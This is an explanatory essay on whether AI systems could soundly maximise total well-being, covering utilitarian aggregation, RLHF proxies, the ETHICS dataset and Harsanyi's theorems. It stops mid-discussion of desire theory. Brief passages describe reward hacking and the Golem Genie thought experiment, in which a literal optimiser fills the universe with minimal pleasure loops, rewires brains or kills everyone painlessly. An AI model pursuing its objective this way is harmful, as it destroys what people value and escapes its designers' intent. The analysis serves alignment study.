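# Can Maximising Total Well-Being Be a Sound Objective for Machines?

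## What would it mean for a machine to maximise well-being?

Utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, with everyone counted equally. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill gave it its classical form in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and it has influenced economics and public policy since. Well-being means what is good in itself for the one who has it, not just useful for getting something else. Money is useful in this sense, and the enjoyment or friendship it helps someone gain may count as well-being. Because utilitarianism ranks outcomes by a single total, it seems like the kind of goal that engineers already give to machines. Researchers have tried to program it directly, and others have claimed to find it in machines whose designers never mentioned ethics.

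### The parts of the sum

*Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook, divides utilitarianism into four claims, and a critic can reject any one of them while keeping the rest. Consequentialism is the claim that only outcomes count, so breaking a promise is not wrong in itself and may be the best act available if it saves a life. Welfarism adds that only well-being counts in an outcome, so anyone who thinks inequality is bad even where it harms nobody is not a utilitarian. Impartiality gives a unit of well-being the same value whoever has it, whether a stranger or a sister. Aggregation adds up the individual amounts, which implies that improving five lives by some amount is five times as good as improving one life by that amount, and that preventing enough mild headaches would be better than saving a life.

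For n people, with w₁ standing for the well-being of the first person and so on, the quantity to maximise is

W = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

Suppose a town can pay for an evening bus or a swimming pool, and three residents would end up with these invented amounts of well-being:

| Policy | Ana | Ben | Carla | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Pool | 10 | 9 | 1 | 20 |

The pool wins because Ana and Ben gain 7 between them and Carla loses 5. Carla ending up far below the others doesn't count in itself, and neither would a promise to her that the bus was coming. Maximising the total can also go against the majority. If the pool raised Ana and Ben only to 7 each, its total would be 15 and the bus would win, although two of the three people would be better off with the pool. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore calls the slogan "the greatest happiness for the greatest number"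 misleading, since a small gain to most people can add up to less than the loss to the rest.

Nobody choosing a policy knows exactly how much well-being it will produce, so in practice a utilitarian maximises the expected total, multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives (100 expected lives) is then better than a 50% chance of saving 150 (75 expected lives).

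### What an objective is

An objective is the quantity that a machine is built or trained to make as large as possible. In machine learning, a developer supplies a way of scoring what the system does, and an algorithm adjusts the system's internal numbers a little at a time to raise the score. In reinforcement learning, one form of machine learning, the system acts, receives a numerical reward, and learns which actions bring the most reward over the long run. For a chess program, the reward can be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

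No one can write down such a formula for a good chatbot answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters instead compare pairs of answers. Developers train a second model to predict which answer the raters will prefer, and then train the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. The objective is therefore a prediction of what raters will approve of. It is at best a measurable proxy for well-being, since a rater can like an answer that does the reader no good.

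### Two things called utility

Moral philosophers often use "utility" as another word for well-being. Economists and decision theorists usually use it instead for a number that represents how strongly someone prefers an outcome, inferred from their choices between gambles. This report calls that number preference utility. For example, suppose Carla prefers a week by the sea to a week at home, and a week at home to a week at work. We set the utility of the sea at 1 and of work at 0. She can then choose either a week at home for certain or a lottery that gives her the sea with probability p and work otherwise. If she is indifferent between them when p is 0.7, home has a utility of 0.7.

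The 1 and the 0 were arbitrary, since utilities of 15, 12 and 5 for sea, home and work describe the same choices. Rescaling, which means multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number or adding a constant, never changes that person's preferences, but it can change a sum. If we double Carla's figures in the table, from 6 and 1 to 12 and 2, the bus now wins by 24 to 21. If the figures are amounts of well-being, doubling hers misstates how well her life goes. If they are preference utilities, doubling hers only changes the units, and we cannot tell from her choices which units are right.

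The two quantities can also part company within one life. Someone may care a great deal that strangers abroad get clean water and never find out whether they did. Her preference is strong, yet it is at least unclear that her own life goes better when it is satisfied. An argument that begins with preference utility and ends with well-being needs a premise to connect them, and writers often leave it out. (John Harsanyi's theorem, the best-known formal case for adding, is a standing example of the dispute.)

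*Human-Compatible AI*, a magazine article by Gardels, objected that human values are too diverse for machines to be aligned with any one set of them, and included a reply from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Russell wrote that a simple utilitarian AI that maximised the sum of utilities for all of humanity "necessarily implements exactly the plurality of values you describe". If an action affects only people with communitarian values, the machine follows those values; if it affects people who disagree, there have to be trade-offs, whoever makes the choice. Russell means preferences here, and explains that value in his technical sense measures the desirability of "anything from pizza to paradise". He offers the summing machine as an illustration, and has warned in his own work against putting fixed values into machines at all.

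His reply answers the charge that a single objective must impose a single way of life, but it leaves open how the sum should treat preferences that most people would refuse to count. Russell adds that if one person's religious belief requires killing another, the victim's right to life trumps that belief "every time". A plain sum does not guarantee this. Enough believers with strong enough preferences would outweigh the victim, so "every time" has to be added as a separate constraint.

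### Standard and procedure

Nearly all utilitarians accept utilitarianism as a standard for judging outcomes but don't use it as a procedure for choosing acts. In *Act utilitarianism*, Eggleston (2014) associates this distinction with the philosophers R. M. Hare and Peter Railton. *Types of Utilitarianism* illustrates it with the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's comparison to golf, in which physics determines where the ball lands but good golfers don't calculate the physics before they swing. Working out the consequences of each act is slow and error-prone, so a person who keeps promises and tells the truth out of habit will probably do more good than one who recalculates every time.

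A machine that optimises its standard directly closes this gap by using the standard as its decision procedure. It estimates W for every available act and takes the act with the highest estimate, so errors in the estimates directly affect what it does. If a hundred acts would all actually produce a total of 50, and the estimates are off by up to 10 in either direction, the machine will choose an act with an estimate close to 60, and it will choose it because of the error. A firm rule against deception protects a human utilitarian from some of these errors by ruling out deceptive acts, however good they look. The direct optimiser keeps such a rule only while it estimates that keeping it will produce a higher W.

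Designers can, for instance, train a system to follow rules and use W only to choose those rules. W is then the designers' standard, but it is no longer the machine's objective.

### Attempts to build it, and claims to have found it

In 2004 three American researchers published a method for computing the sum and named their program Jeremy. It implemented hedonistic act utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one likely to bring the greatest net pleasure to everyone affected. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes how it works. The user enters each possible action and each person it affects, picks one of five levels from "very pleasurable" to "very displeasurable", and says how likely the effect is. Jeremy converts the levels to 2, 1, 0, –1 or –2 and the likelihoods to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. For each action, it multiplies the two numbers for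 each person and adds the results.

An action that is very likely to be very pleasurable for Ana (2 × 0.8 = 1.6) and somewhat likely to be somewhat displeasurable for Ben (–1 × 0.5 = –0.5) scores 1.1. An action that is very likely to be somewhat pleasurable for both scores 1.6 (0.8 + 0.8), so Jeremy recommends the second action. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) reports that the 2004 method also multiplied by how long the pleasure would last.

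Anderson and colleagues concluded that a machine could follow the theory at least as well as a person given the same data, and perhaps better, since it would do the arithmetic strictly, show no favouritism and consider every option. The condition about data matters a great deal, because Jeremy only did the adding and relied on the user's rough guesses for everything difficult about utilitarianism.

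The researchers gave up the theory anyway, because they thought it could permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones, and they took the verdict of most ethicists against this as decisive. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) describes their next system, W.D., which weighed several duties instead of obeying one. This approach comes from the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that duties such as keeping promises and avoiding harm can sometimes override one another. In their part of *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), the two Andersons recommended that humans stay in the loop where people disagree about the ethics. Consequentialism more broadly still has defenders, including Della Foresta (2020), who argues in *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics* that it is the most plausible basis for a machine's ethics.

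*Expected Utilitarianism* (Roff, 2020) makes the more sweeping claim that every reinforcement learner is already a crude kind of hedonistic act utilitarian. Roff argues that the learner and the utilitarian both choose present acts by their effect on some future total, and that both rely on a signal that is not itself moral, reward for the learner and pleasure for the utilitarian. She expects the old objections to utilitarianism to return as safety problems, such as systems that collect reward in ways their designers never intended.

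Reinforcement learning and act utilitarianism both maximise something, but the parallel fails in most other respects. A chess program maximises a reward that doesn't include anyone's well-being. The designer chooses the reward, which need not be impartial or a sum over people. It need not even depend on outcomes, because a designer can penalise an act such as lying whatever its consequences. Roff overlooks impartiality when she illustrates act utilitarianism with a person who jumps a queue because it will benefit him more. An act utilitarian would also have to count everyone he pushed past. Reinforcement learning is a way to pursue W if someone manages to put W into the reward. Roff's argument that the procedure is hard to keep separate from the standard is stronger, and it seems right for a system that maximises its reward directly.

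Also in 2020, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, tried to learn the individual terms of the sum from data. Their ETHICS dataset tests language models on several moral theories. For the utilitarian part, paid workers wrote pairs of short scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant each would be for the person in it, taking the point of view of a typical American. Other workers ranked them again, and the researchers dropped pairs that caused substantial disagreement, which left about 23,000. A model reads one scenario s and returns one number, U(s). For a pair in which s₁ is the more pleasant, training reduces the loss

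–log σ(U(s₁) – U(s₂))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the model puts s₁ ahead by 2, the loss is about 0.13; if it puts s₁ behind by 2, the loss is about 2.13. RLHF commonly trains its preference-predicting model with a loss of the same form.

The best model ordered 81.9% of ordinary test pairs correctly and 67.4% of a deliberately harder set, where guessing gives 50%. Another model gave some absurd scores, rating winning $100,000 at 15.2 and winning $101,000 at 14.9, and scoring the death of everyone on Earth above a severe car accident. These models were small by present standards, so their mistakes are a poor guide to what a current model would do.

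A limit in the method matters more, because better models would not remove it. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it, and the test checks only the order within pairs. To add up well-being, we need to know how large each gain is and whether a life is above or below zero. The paper also moves between all the quantities distinguished above. Hendrycks and colleagues quote a definition of utilitarianism in terms of well-being, restate it for computer scientists as maximising the expected sum of everyone's utility functions, and then train models on pleasantness.

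### What developers now say they want

The leading developers do not describe their models as maximising total well-being. *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), in which Anthropic sets out the intended character of its Claude models, says in its shortest summary that Claude should be "exceptionally helpful while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world". Anthropic also wants Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent". A commentator in Lawfare reads the document as Aristotelian virtue ethics, concerned with disposition rather than rules or calculations.

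The Model Spec, OpenAI's counterpart, is built around a chain of command that determines whose instructions prevail when those of OpenAI, developers and users conflict. *Our approach to the Model Spec* also commits the company to optimising responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time spent without benefit. This commitment comes closest to well-being, but it concerns the current user and does not add up well-being across everyone. These statements describe intended behaviour, which may differ from what training rewards.

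The fact that developers have not adopted the sum does not show that it would be a bad objective, but there are many other objections to it. Some critics deny that gains to Ana and Ben can ever make up for Carla's loss. Others question what w stands for. Philosophers disagree about whether well-being is pleasure, getting what one wants, or having goods such as knowledge and friendship whether or not one wants them, and a machine would need one of these in a form it could detect. It would also have to put Ana's life and Carla's on a single scale. The number of people, n, is not fixed either, so a machine might raise W by replacing existing people with happier ones. Finally, some hold that value rests on the survival of living things rather than on how well their lives go, because nothing goes well or badly for anyone who is not alive.

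## Why add well-being up at all?

Bentham told his readers to add up an act's good and bad effects on each person, but neither he nor Mill argued for adding. Someone who agrees that only well-being counts could instead judge an outcome by its worst-off person, or give extra weight to gains for people who have little. The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He derived a sum from premises about choice under risk, none of which mentions adding. In *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) consider his argument a strong candidate for the most important contribution to ethical theory in the last century, and think philosophers have neglected it because of the mathematics.

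### The aggregation theorem

A gamble, in this argument, is any choice that leads to various outcomes with known probabilities. Harsanyi's theorem has three premises:

- Each person's preferences over gambles satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. She can rank any two gambles, and her rankings never go in a circle. No outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it could never be worth taking. If she prefers one gamble to another, she still does when the same chance of some third gamble is mixed into both (this axiom is called independence).
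- The social preferences, which rank gambles for the group as a whole, satisfy the same axioms.
- If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, society is indifferent too.

The first premise gives each person a preference utility, u, for which the value of a gamble is the average of the values of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The second gives society a number W that works the same way. The theorem concludes that

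W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

where each a is a fixed weight on one person and b is a constant.

Two people are enough to show why. Suppose Ana might get a bicycle and Ben might get a guitar, neither cares what the other gets, and each gives getting nothing a utility of 0. In one gamble, a fair coin decides whether both get their presents or neither does. In another, the coin decides which one of them gets a present. Ana has a 50% chance of the bicycle either way and Ben has a 50% chance of the guitar either way, so both are indifferent, and by the third premise society is too. That means

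½W(both) + ½W(neither) = ½W(only Ana) + ½W(only Ben)

and therefore

W(both) = W(only Ana) + W(only Ben) – W(neither)

The social value of the two presents is now split into a part for Ana and a part for Ben, but we still need to show that Ana's part is proportional to her utility. Suppose a car has a utility of 1 for her and the bicycle 0.7, so that she is indifferent between the bicycle and a 70% chance of the car. Ben gets nothing in either case, so he and society are indifferent too. Let b be W(neither) and a₁ be the amount that giving Ana the car adds to b. Then W(only Ana) is 0.7a₁ + b, or a₁u₁ + b. By the same steps, W(only Ben) is a₂u₂ + b. Substituting both into the equation above gives W(both) = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + b. With n people, a lottery with n equally likely results replaces the coin.

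This derivation assumes that any result for Ana can be combined with any result for Ben. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that Harsanyi relied on this assumption from the start but did not state it until 1992. Later proofs drop the assumption, but the weights are then no longer unique.

The argument depends most on the comparison of the two coin tosses. The first toss always leaves Ana and Ben equal, while the second always leaves one with a present and the other without. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself will prefer the first toss and has to reject the third premise. Harsanyi held the premise because he thought society has no interests apart from those of its members. He wanted to exclude the interests of "a superindividual state or of impersonal cultural values".

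### The missing weights

The three premises put no limits on the weights. In the town that had to choose between a bus and a pool, the bus gave Ana, Ben and Carla 6 each and the pool gave them 10, 9 and 1. If we treat those figures as preference utilities, each of the following sets of weights satisfies all three premises:

| Weights on Ana, Ben and Carla | Bus | Pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 18 | 20 |
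| 1, 1, 2 | 24 | 21 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 6 | 10 |
| 1, 1, –1 | 6 | 18 |

The third row makes Ana a dictator and the fourth counts harm to Carla as a benefit. A stronger version of the third premise rules both out. It also requires society to prefer a gamble if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative, which makes every weight positive.

The first two rows remain, and they lead to different choices about what the town should build, just as the totals did when we doubled Carla's figures. We still need a way to compare her units with Ana's, and the theorem doesn't provide one. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves otherwise defends Harsanyi but accepts the criticism that he established at most a weighted sum. If we can already tell when Carla is exactly as well off as Ana, we can get equal weights by adding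 a premise that swapping their levels of well-being makes an outcome neither better nor worse.

Popular versions of the argument tend to skip this step. In *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, a post on an effective altruism forum, friends choose a restaurant by scoring each option, such as 10 for a favourite or –5 for one they hate, and adding the scores. The post presents this as the only reasonable way for a group to decide. But the friends have already agreed on a common scale, and the theorem gives no reason to think that one person's 10 is worth as much as another's.

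### The impartial observer

Harsanyi's other main argument assumes impartiality. He imagined a rational and sympathetic observer who has an equal chance of becoming each person affected by a policy, with that person's tastes and circumstances. He argued that the morally better policy is the one this observer would prefer.

An observer with an equal chance of being Ana, Ben or Carla expects a utility of 6 from the bus and about 6.7 from the pool, so she picks the pool and accepts the risk of being Carla. Her expected utility is the average of the three people's utilities, and as long as the number of people stays the same, the option with the highest average also has the highest total.

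The observer also has to put the three lives on one scale. When she imagines being Ana, she ranks gambles as Ana does, so her utility for a life as Ana is a rescaling of Ana's own. Having an equal chance of being each person makes her impartial between them, but it doesn't determine how much each has at stake, so she has to decide for herself how Ana's best and worst outcomes compare with Carla's. Two observers could decide differently, and they would then maximise different sums.

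The philosopher John Rawls used a similar device but reached a different conclusion. He denied that people who don't know who they will be should rely on probabilities, and thought they would choose the arrangement in which the worst-off person does best. Here that is the bus, which leaves Carla with 6 rather than 1. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk side with Harsanyi, and Greaves calls Rawls's decision rule highly non-standard. Following the rule literally would mean rejecting any gain to Ana and Ben, however large, to spare Carla the smallest loss.

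### Is it well-being that the theorem adds?

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection, which would remain even if everyone agreed on the weights. The theorem is about adding preference utilities, but utilitarians want to add well-being. Suppose the town's figures measure well-being, and each person's preference utility is the square root of their well-being. Such a person is cautious enough to take a certain 25 (a utility of 5) over an even chance of 64 or nothing (an expected utility of 4), although the gamble offers 32 on average. Her preferences satisfy every axiom, so the theorem applies to her. With equal weights, the utilities add up to about 7.35 for the bus and 7.16 for the pool, so the bus ranks first by total utility even though the pool produces more total well-being.

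Adding up the square roots of people's well-being gives extra weight to gains for those who are badly off, as prioritarianism does. The theorem therefore supports prioritarianism if people ought to be cautious about their own well-being, and utilitarianism if they ought to be neutral about risk. Neutrality has the awkward consequence that an even chance of doubling your well-being or losing all of it is exactly as good for you as keeping what you have. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk defend neutrality indirectly, arguing that once we add impartiality, everyone must have the same attitude to risk, and that neutrality stands out because it is symmetrical. This seems a weak reason to choose it, since everyone could just as well share the same mild caution.

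Harsanyi never accepted that there was a gap to fill. He replied that Sen wanted economists to go on maximising a sum of utilities while "carefully disguising the fact that we are utilitarians". Greaves thinks he was right, though for a reason he didn't give. She compares well-being to the size of boxes. Anyone can tell which of two cubic boxes is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the width, twice the area of a face or twice the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. Likewise, she argues, the early utilitarians' use of "well-being" settled which lives were better than others, but not by how much. Measuring the differences by choices between gambles makes the word more precise without replacing the concept. If she is right, Sen and Weymark can't point to a separate quantity that Harsanyi failed to add up.

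Greaves looks for rival ways of measuring the differences and finds problems with each. One is to count the smallest steps between one level of happiness and another, but this assumes happiness comes in steps. Another is to use a physical quantity, such as the firing rate of certain neurons, but nobody knows whether happiness depends on a quantity like that.

Her reply is convincing if no other measure of well-being is available, but it is much less helpful to an engineer who already has one. Jeremy's five levels of pleasure did not come from choices between gambles, and neither did the pleasantness scores that Hendrycks and colleagues trained models to produce. If a designer uses such numbers in W, the theorem gives no reason to add the numbers rather than their square roots.

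Greaves also restates Harsanyi's theorem in terms of which gambles are better for a person, rather than which ones she prefers. This avoids counting someone's wish for strangers to have clean water as part of her own well-being. It also means a machine can't simply infer her utilities from her choices, because she may choose things that aren't better for her.

### One kidney and a fair coin

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a comment on Harsanyi's article, the economist Peter Diamond (1967) disputed the premise that social preferences satisfy the axioms. Suppose a hospital has one kidney, and Ana and Ben need it equally. Whoever gets it has a utility of 1 and the other has 0. With equal weights, W is 1 whoever gets the kidney. If the hospital tosses a fair coin, expected W is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1, which is also 1. Judged by expected W, tossing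 the coin is therefore exactly as good as just giving Ana the kidney. Most people think the toss is better, because it gives Ben a chance.

Independence rules out this preference. If giving the kidney to Ben is exactly as good as giving it to Ana, then replacing "Ben" with "Ana" on one side of the coin can't make the toss any worse. The coin would then have "Ana" on both sides, so giving her the kidney outright is no worse than tossing the original coin.

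A utilitarian can reply that tossing a coin would raise total well-being in any realistic case, because hospitals that toss coins are harder to bribe and patients who lose a fair toss resent it less. This is true, but Diamond stipulates that nothing else differs, and the toss still seems fairer.

Another reply is to count fairness as part of the outcomes. Losing a fair toss might be better for Ben than being passed over, say 0.1 instead of 0. The toss then has an expected W of 1.05, and the axioms hold. This works only if unfairness is bad for Ben himself. If he never learns how the hospital decided, it is not obvious that his life goes any worse.

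Now suppose the coin comes up for Ana. The hospital can give her the kidney or toss again. If a toss is always better than simply giving it to her, the hospital should keep tossing forever. To stop, it has to remember that Ben has already had his chance. People do this without thinking, but a machine that ranks its options only by their future results would need past chances written into its objective.

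### Ninety and ten, or fifty each

Suppose one policy gives Ana a well-being of 90 and Ben 10, and another gives them 50 each. Both total 100, so the policies rank equally, and if Ana's 90 became 91, the unequal policy would rank higher. Critics, including Rawls, object that ranking policies this way ignores the separateness of persons. Someone who has a miserable year in exchange for several good ones gets the benefit herself, they argue, but Ben gets nothing from Ana's extra 40, so it can't make up for the 40 he goes without.

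Utilitarians have a good reply to part of this. The figures measure well-being but are easy to misread as money. Moving money from rich to poor usually raises total well-being, because a poor person gains more from it. For the two policies to produce the same total, going from 50 to 90 has to do as much for Ana as going from 10 to 50 does for Ben. Cases like that may be rare, and our intuitions about them may be unreliable. Utilitarians can also point out that refusing to trade one person's loss for another's gain harms people too, since a town that keeps the equal policy makes Ana lose 40 so that Ben can have 40.

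People who still prefer the equal policy can keep adding and become prioritarians, for example by adding the square roots of people's well-being. The total is then about 14.1 for the equal policy and 12.6 for the unequal one. This addresses the worry about inequality but not the one about compensation. On the plain sum, 41 people who each go from 50 to 51 outweigh Ben's fall from 50 to 10. With square roots, it takes 56. Someone who thinks no number of tiny gains to others could make up for Ben's loss has to give up adding altogether, including the theorem's weighted sums.

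That means rejecting one of Harsanyi's premises, most naturally the one about shared indifference. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Ana gets 92 and Ben 10, or the other way round, and that these numbers are now preference utilities. Both expect 51 from the toss, so both prefer it to a certain 50 each. An egalitarian who insists on 50 each is overruling what everyone affected wants. She can answer that she knows, before the coin lands, that the resulting distribution will be one she thinks is worse than 50 each. Greaves cites Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve, who argue that we should decide as we would with full information. The theorem doesn't settle this dispute, because nobody who cares about equality for its own sake has a reason to accept the premise.

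### When people disagree about the facts

The argument so far assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) asked what happens when two people who disagree about them build a machine to act for both. He looked for Pareto-optimal policies, meaning that no other policy is better for one person without being worse for the other, as judged by each person's own beliefs. Harsanyi's fixed weights are inadequate for finding these policies.

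Critch and Russell (2017) illustrate the problem in *Servant of Many Masters*, where a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each has a utility of 30 for a whole cake, 20 for half and 0 for none. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, Bob is 90% sure it will be green, and neither cares about the colour. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets a utility of 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27, so both prefer this policy.

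No robot with fixed weights can follow it. If Alice's share of the weight is below one third, the robot gives Bob the whole cake whatever its colour. If her share is between one third and two thirds, it always splits the cake, and if her share is above two thirds, it always gives Alice the whole cake. At exactly one third or two thirds, the robot is indifferent between two of these options and can let the colour decide, but one person still expects at most 20.

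The Pareto-optimal robot updates the weights as it makes observations, multiplying each person's starting weight by the probability that person gave to those observations. It uses each person's own beliefs to estimate what they would gain. If the weights start out equal and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.9 and Bob's 0.1. Giving Alice everything then scores 27, splitting the cake scores 20 and giving Bob everything scores 3. In effect the robot settles a bet between them. If they had the same beliefs, both weights would always change by the same factor, so Harsanyi's fixed weights are a special case.

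Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, ran a small test of this in a simulated grid world. One person wanted the machine to reach the first of two goals and believed that its moves always succeed. The other wanted it to reach the second and believed that a move fails 20% of the time. In the simulation where moves always succeeded, the machine set off for the second goal, then turned towards the first after eight moves. By then the second person's weight, relative to the first person's, had fallen to about 17% of its starting value (0.8⁸). In the simulation where moves could fail, the first move did, and the first person's weight dropped to zero. Desai and colleagues also simulated what the losing person would expect at each stage, since someone who sees the machine turn away from their goal may be tempted to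 end the cooperation.

This is a good account of what two owners would agree to before switching a machine on, and Critch and Russell hoped it would make countries more willing to share powerful AI systems than to race to build them. It is much harder to accept as an account of whose well-being counts. Bob's mistake about the colour of a cake doesn't make his hunger matter less, yet the well-being of people with little education or poor information would tend to count for less over time. Alice and Bob also agree on the policy for opposite reasons, since each expects to win the same bet. Greaves mentions an argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people have authority over their own tastes but that their beliefs about facts don't deserve the same deference. On that view, the robot should use the best available probabilities for everyone and keep the weights fixed, although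 Alice and Bob would then each expect 20 from it when they could have expected 27.

The result also depends on the strong assumption that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree after taking that difference into account. Two people who hadn't compared their evidence should do that before they bet.

### What a designer can take from the theorem

If a designer accepts Harsanyi's premises and uses the same probabilities for everyone, the machine should rank gambles by some weighted sum of utilities. Any other ranking will break a premise. For example, a machine built to maximise the expected level of the worst-off person would prefer a coin toss that gives both Ana and Ben a present or gives neither of them one to a toss that gives a present to just one of them. It would spend their money to get the first toss if it had to, even though neither of them cares which toss is used.

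The designer still has to find the weights and needs separate evidence that the numbers being added measure well-being. That evidence is needed even when a reward model, the part of RLHF that predicts which answers raters prefer, turns many people's choices into a single score. Harsanyi's theorem also assumes a fixed group of people. If the machine's actions affect who will exist, as decisions about medicine or housing can over a few decades, his premises do not determine whether adding another happy person makes the outcome better.

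## Which theory of well-being would the machine need?

A designer who accepts Harsanyi's theorem has a reason to add something up, but still has to decide what. The obvious answer is well-being, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry sorts theories of well-being into three families. According to hedonism, well-being consists in pleasure and the absence of pain. According to desire theory, it consists in getting what one wants, or would want if informed. According to objective-list theory, some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

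People who disagree about this can still agree that a hospital was worth building. The disagreement matters much more for a machine that maximises well-being, because of the following argument:

1. The machine needs one quantity, with a value for every outcome it could bring about.
2. The three theories define different quantities and rank some outcomes in opposite orders.
3. A powerful optimiser searches a very wide range of outcomes for the highest score, and the outcomes that score highest on one theory tend to be ones where the theories disagree most.

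"Maximise well-being" is therefore not an objective until someone chooses a theory of well-being, and whoever chooses the theory also chooses what the machine will do with its power.

The third premise is the least obvious. Imagine a machine with 100 units of resources that can help people only by bringing friends together. Each friendship takes 10 units and produces one unit of pleasure, one of satisfied desire and one of friendship. The machine will arrange 10 friendships whichever theory it follows. Now add a drug that produces one unit of pleasure for one unit of resources and does nothing else. A machine that follows hedonism will switch to the drug and produce 100 units of pleasure and no friendships. Pleasure and friendship went together only because the machine had no more efficient way to produce pleasure, and more capable machines will have more options like the drug.

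### Hedonism and the Golem Genie

Bentham measured pleasures by their intensity and duration. If h(t) stands for the intensity of someone's pleasure at time t, and is negative when she is in pain, her well-being is

w = ∫ h(t) dt

over her whole life. Two hours at 3 and one hour at –4 come to 2.

Hedonism is attractive because it is hard to see how anything could benefit a person who never enjoyed it. But the formula allows a long enough life to make up for faint pleasure. If a human life lasts 80 years at an average intensity of 10, an oyster with a pleasure of 0.01 has the better life once it has lived for more than 80,000 years. Some hedonists accept this. Mill instead held that some pleasures, such as reading Shakespeare, are worth more than any amount of animal pleasure. The usual objection is that if the nobility of Shakespeare adds value beyond intensity and duration, pleasantness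 is no longer the only thing that counts. A programmer who followed Mill would also have to specify which pleasures are higher.

The best-known objection to hedonism comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In 1974 he imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, such as the experience of writing a great novel. It would never break down, and you would not know you were connected to it. If hedonism is true and the machine offers more pleasure than your real life would, connecting is better for you. Nozick thought connecting would be a big mistake, because we want to do things and not just have the experience of doing them.

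Hedonists can question this intuition. Someone may refuse because she doubts the machine would work, because other people depend on her, or because she is attached to her current life. But these explanations don't cover every version of the case. Suppose Ana lives a happy and accomplished life. Ben has been inside a machine since birth, and it plays Ana's experiences back to him, adding a little extra pleasure at the end. Hedonism implies that Ben's life is better than Ana's, which most people will find hard to believe.

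The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends a different defence of hedonism. People who chase pleasure directly usually get less of it than people who become absorbed in books or games. Believing that these activities matter in themselves is therefore useful, even if the belief is false, and a hedonist can explain our reaction to Nozick's machine as a product of that belief. This defence is respectable, but it makes a hedonist machine look less safe. The belief is useful only while people have to get their pleasure indirectly, and a machine that can produce pleasure directly doesn't need people to do these activities at all.

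In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) imagine an unstoppable genie that gives you fifty years to hand it a consistent set of moral principles, which it will then enforce throughout the universe for ever. They call it a Golem Genie, after the creature in Jewish folklore that did exactly as it was told. It can reach its goals by methods nobody expected, and it follows its instructions literally, without common sense. They argue that if you gave it hedonism, it would fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasurable experience possible.

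If a mind needs c units of resources to run and has pleasure of intensity h, then R units of resources produce a total of R × h/c, so the optimiser would choose the minds with the highest ratio of pleasure to resources. Suppose a human being needs 1,000 units and has pleasure of intensity 10, while a minimal mind running a pleasant loop needs 1 unit and has pleasure of intensity 1. A million units of resources would produce 10,000 units of pleasure in humans or 1,000,000 in minimal minds.

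The outcome would depend on how the programmer defined pleasure. Muehlhauser and Helm cite neuroscientists who think pleasure is a "gloss" that certain parts of the brain add to sensations. A machine using this definition could alter our brains to add the maximum gloss to the sensation of lying still on the ground. If any reward signal counted as pleasure, the machine could build tiny programs that each store the highest reward value they can hold. A machine that only minimised suffering could kill everyone painlessly.

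A committed hedonist can accept the universe of tiny minds. The minds enjoy themselves as much as anything can, and our distaste for how they live doesn't make any of them suffer. This position is consistent, and it is correct if pleasure is the only good. But a designer needs to be very confident of that before building the machine, because if hedonism is false, almost everything else people care about would be lost.

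The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky cares about some of those other things. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, he recalls a futurist who predicted that pills would replace the joy of scientific discovery and be more fun than the real thing. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible but said he would make sure never to take the pills. He wants the discovery to be real and someone to enjoy it.

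### Desire theory and the easily satisfied

Desire theory explains his refusal easily. Someone who wants to discover something doesn't get what she wants by swallowing a pill, even if the pill convinces her that she has. A simple version of the quantity is

w = s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + …

where each s is the strength of one of her desires, and the matching x is 1 if the desire is satisfied and –1 if it is not. She need never find out which. Economists came to prefer this approach partly because they can observe choices more easily than pleasure. They usually replace the separate desires with preference utility, which ranks whole outcomes.

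Adding up satisfied desires gives bad results even without a powerful machine. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a free, unlimited drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving for it every morning, and severe suffering if you don't take it. If each craving has a strength of 5 and you satisfy it every day for 50 years, becoming an addict adds about 91,000 to your well-being, w, by this measure.

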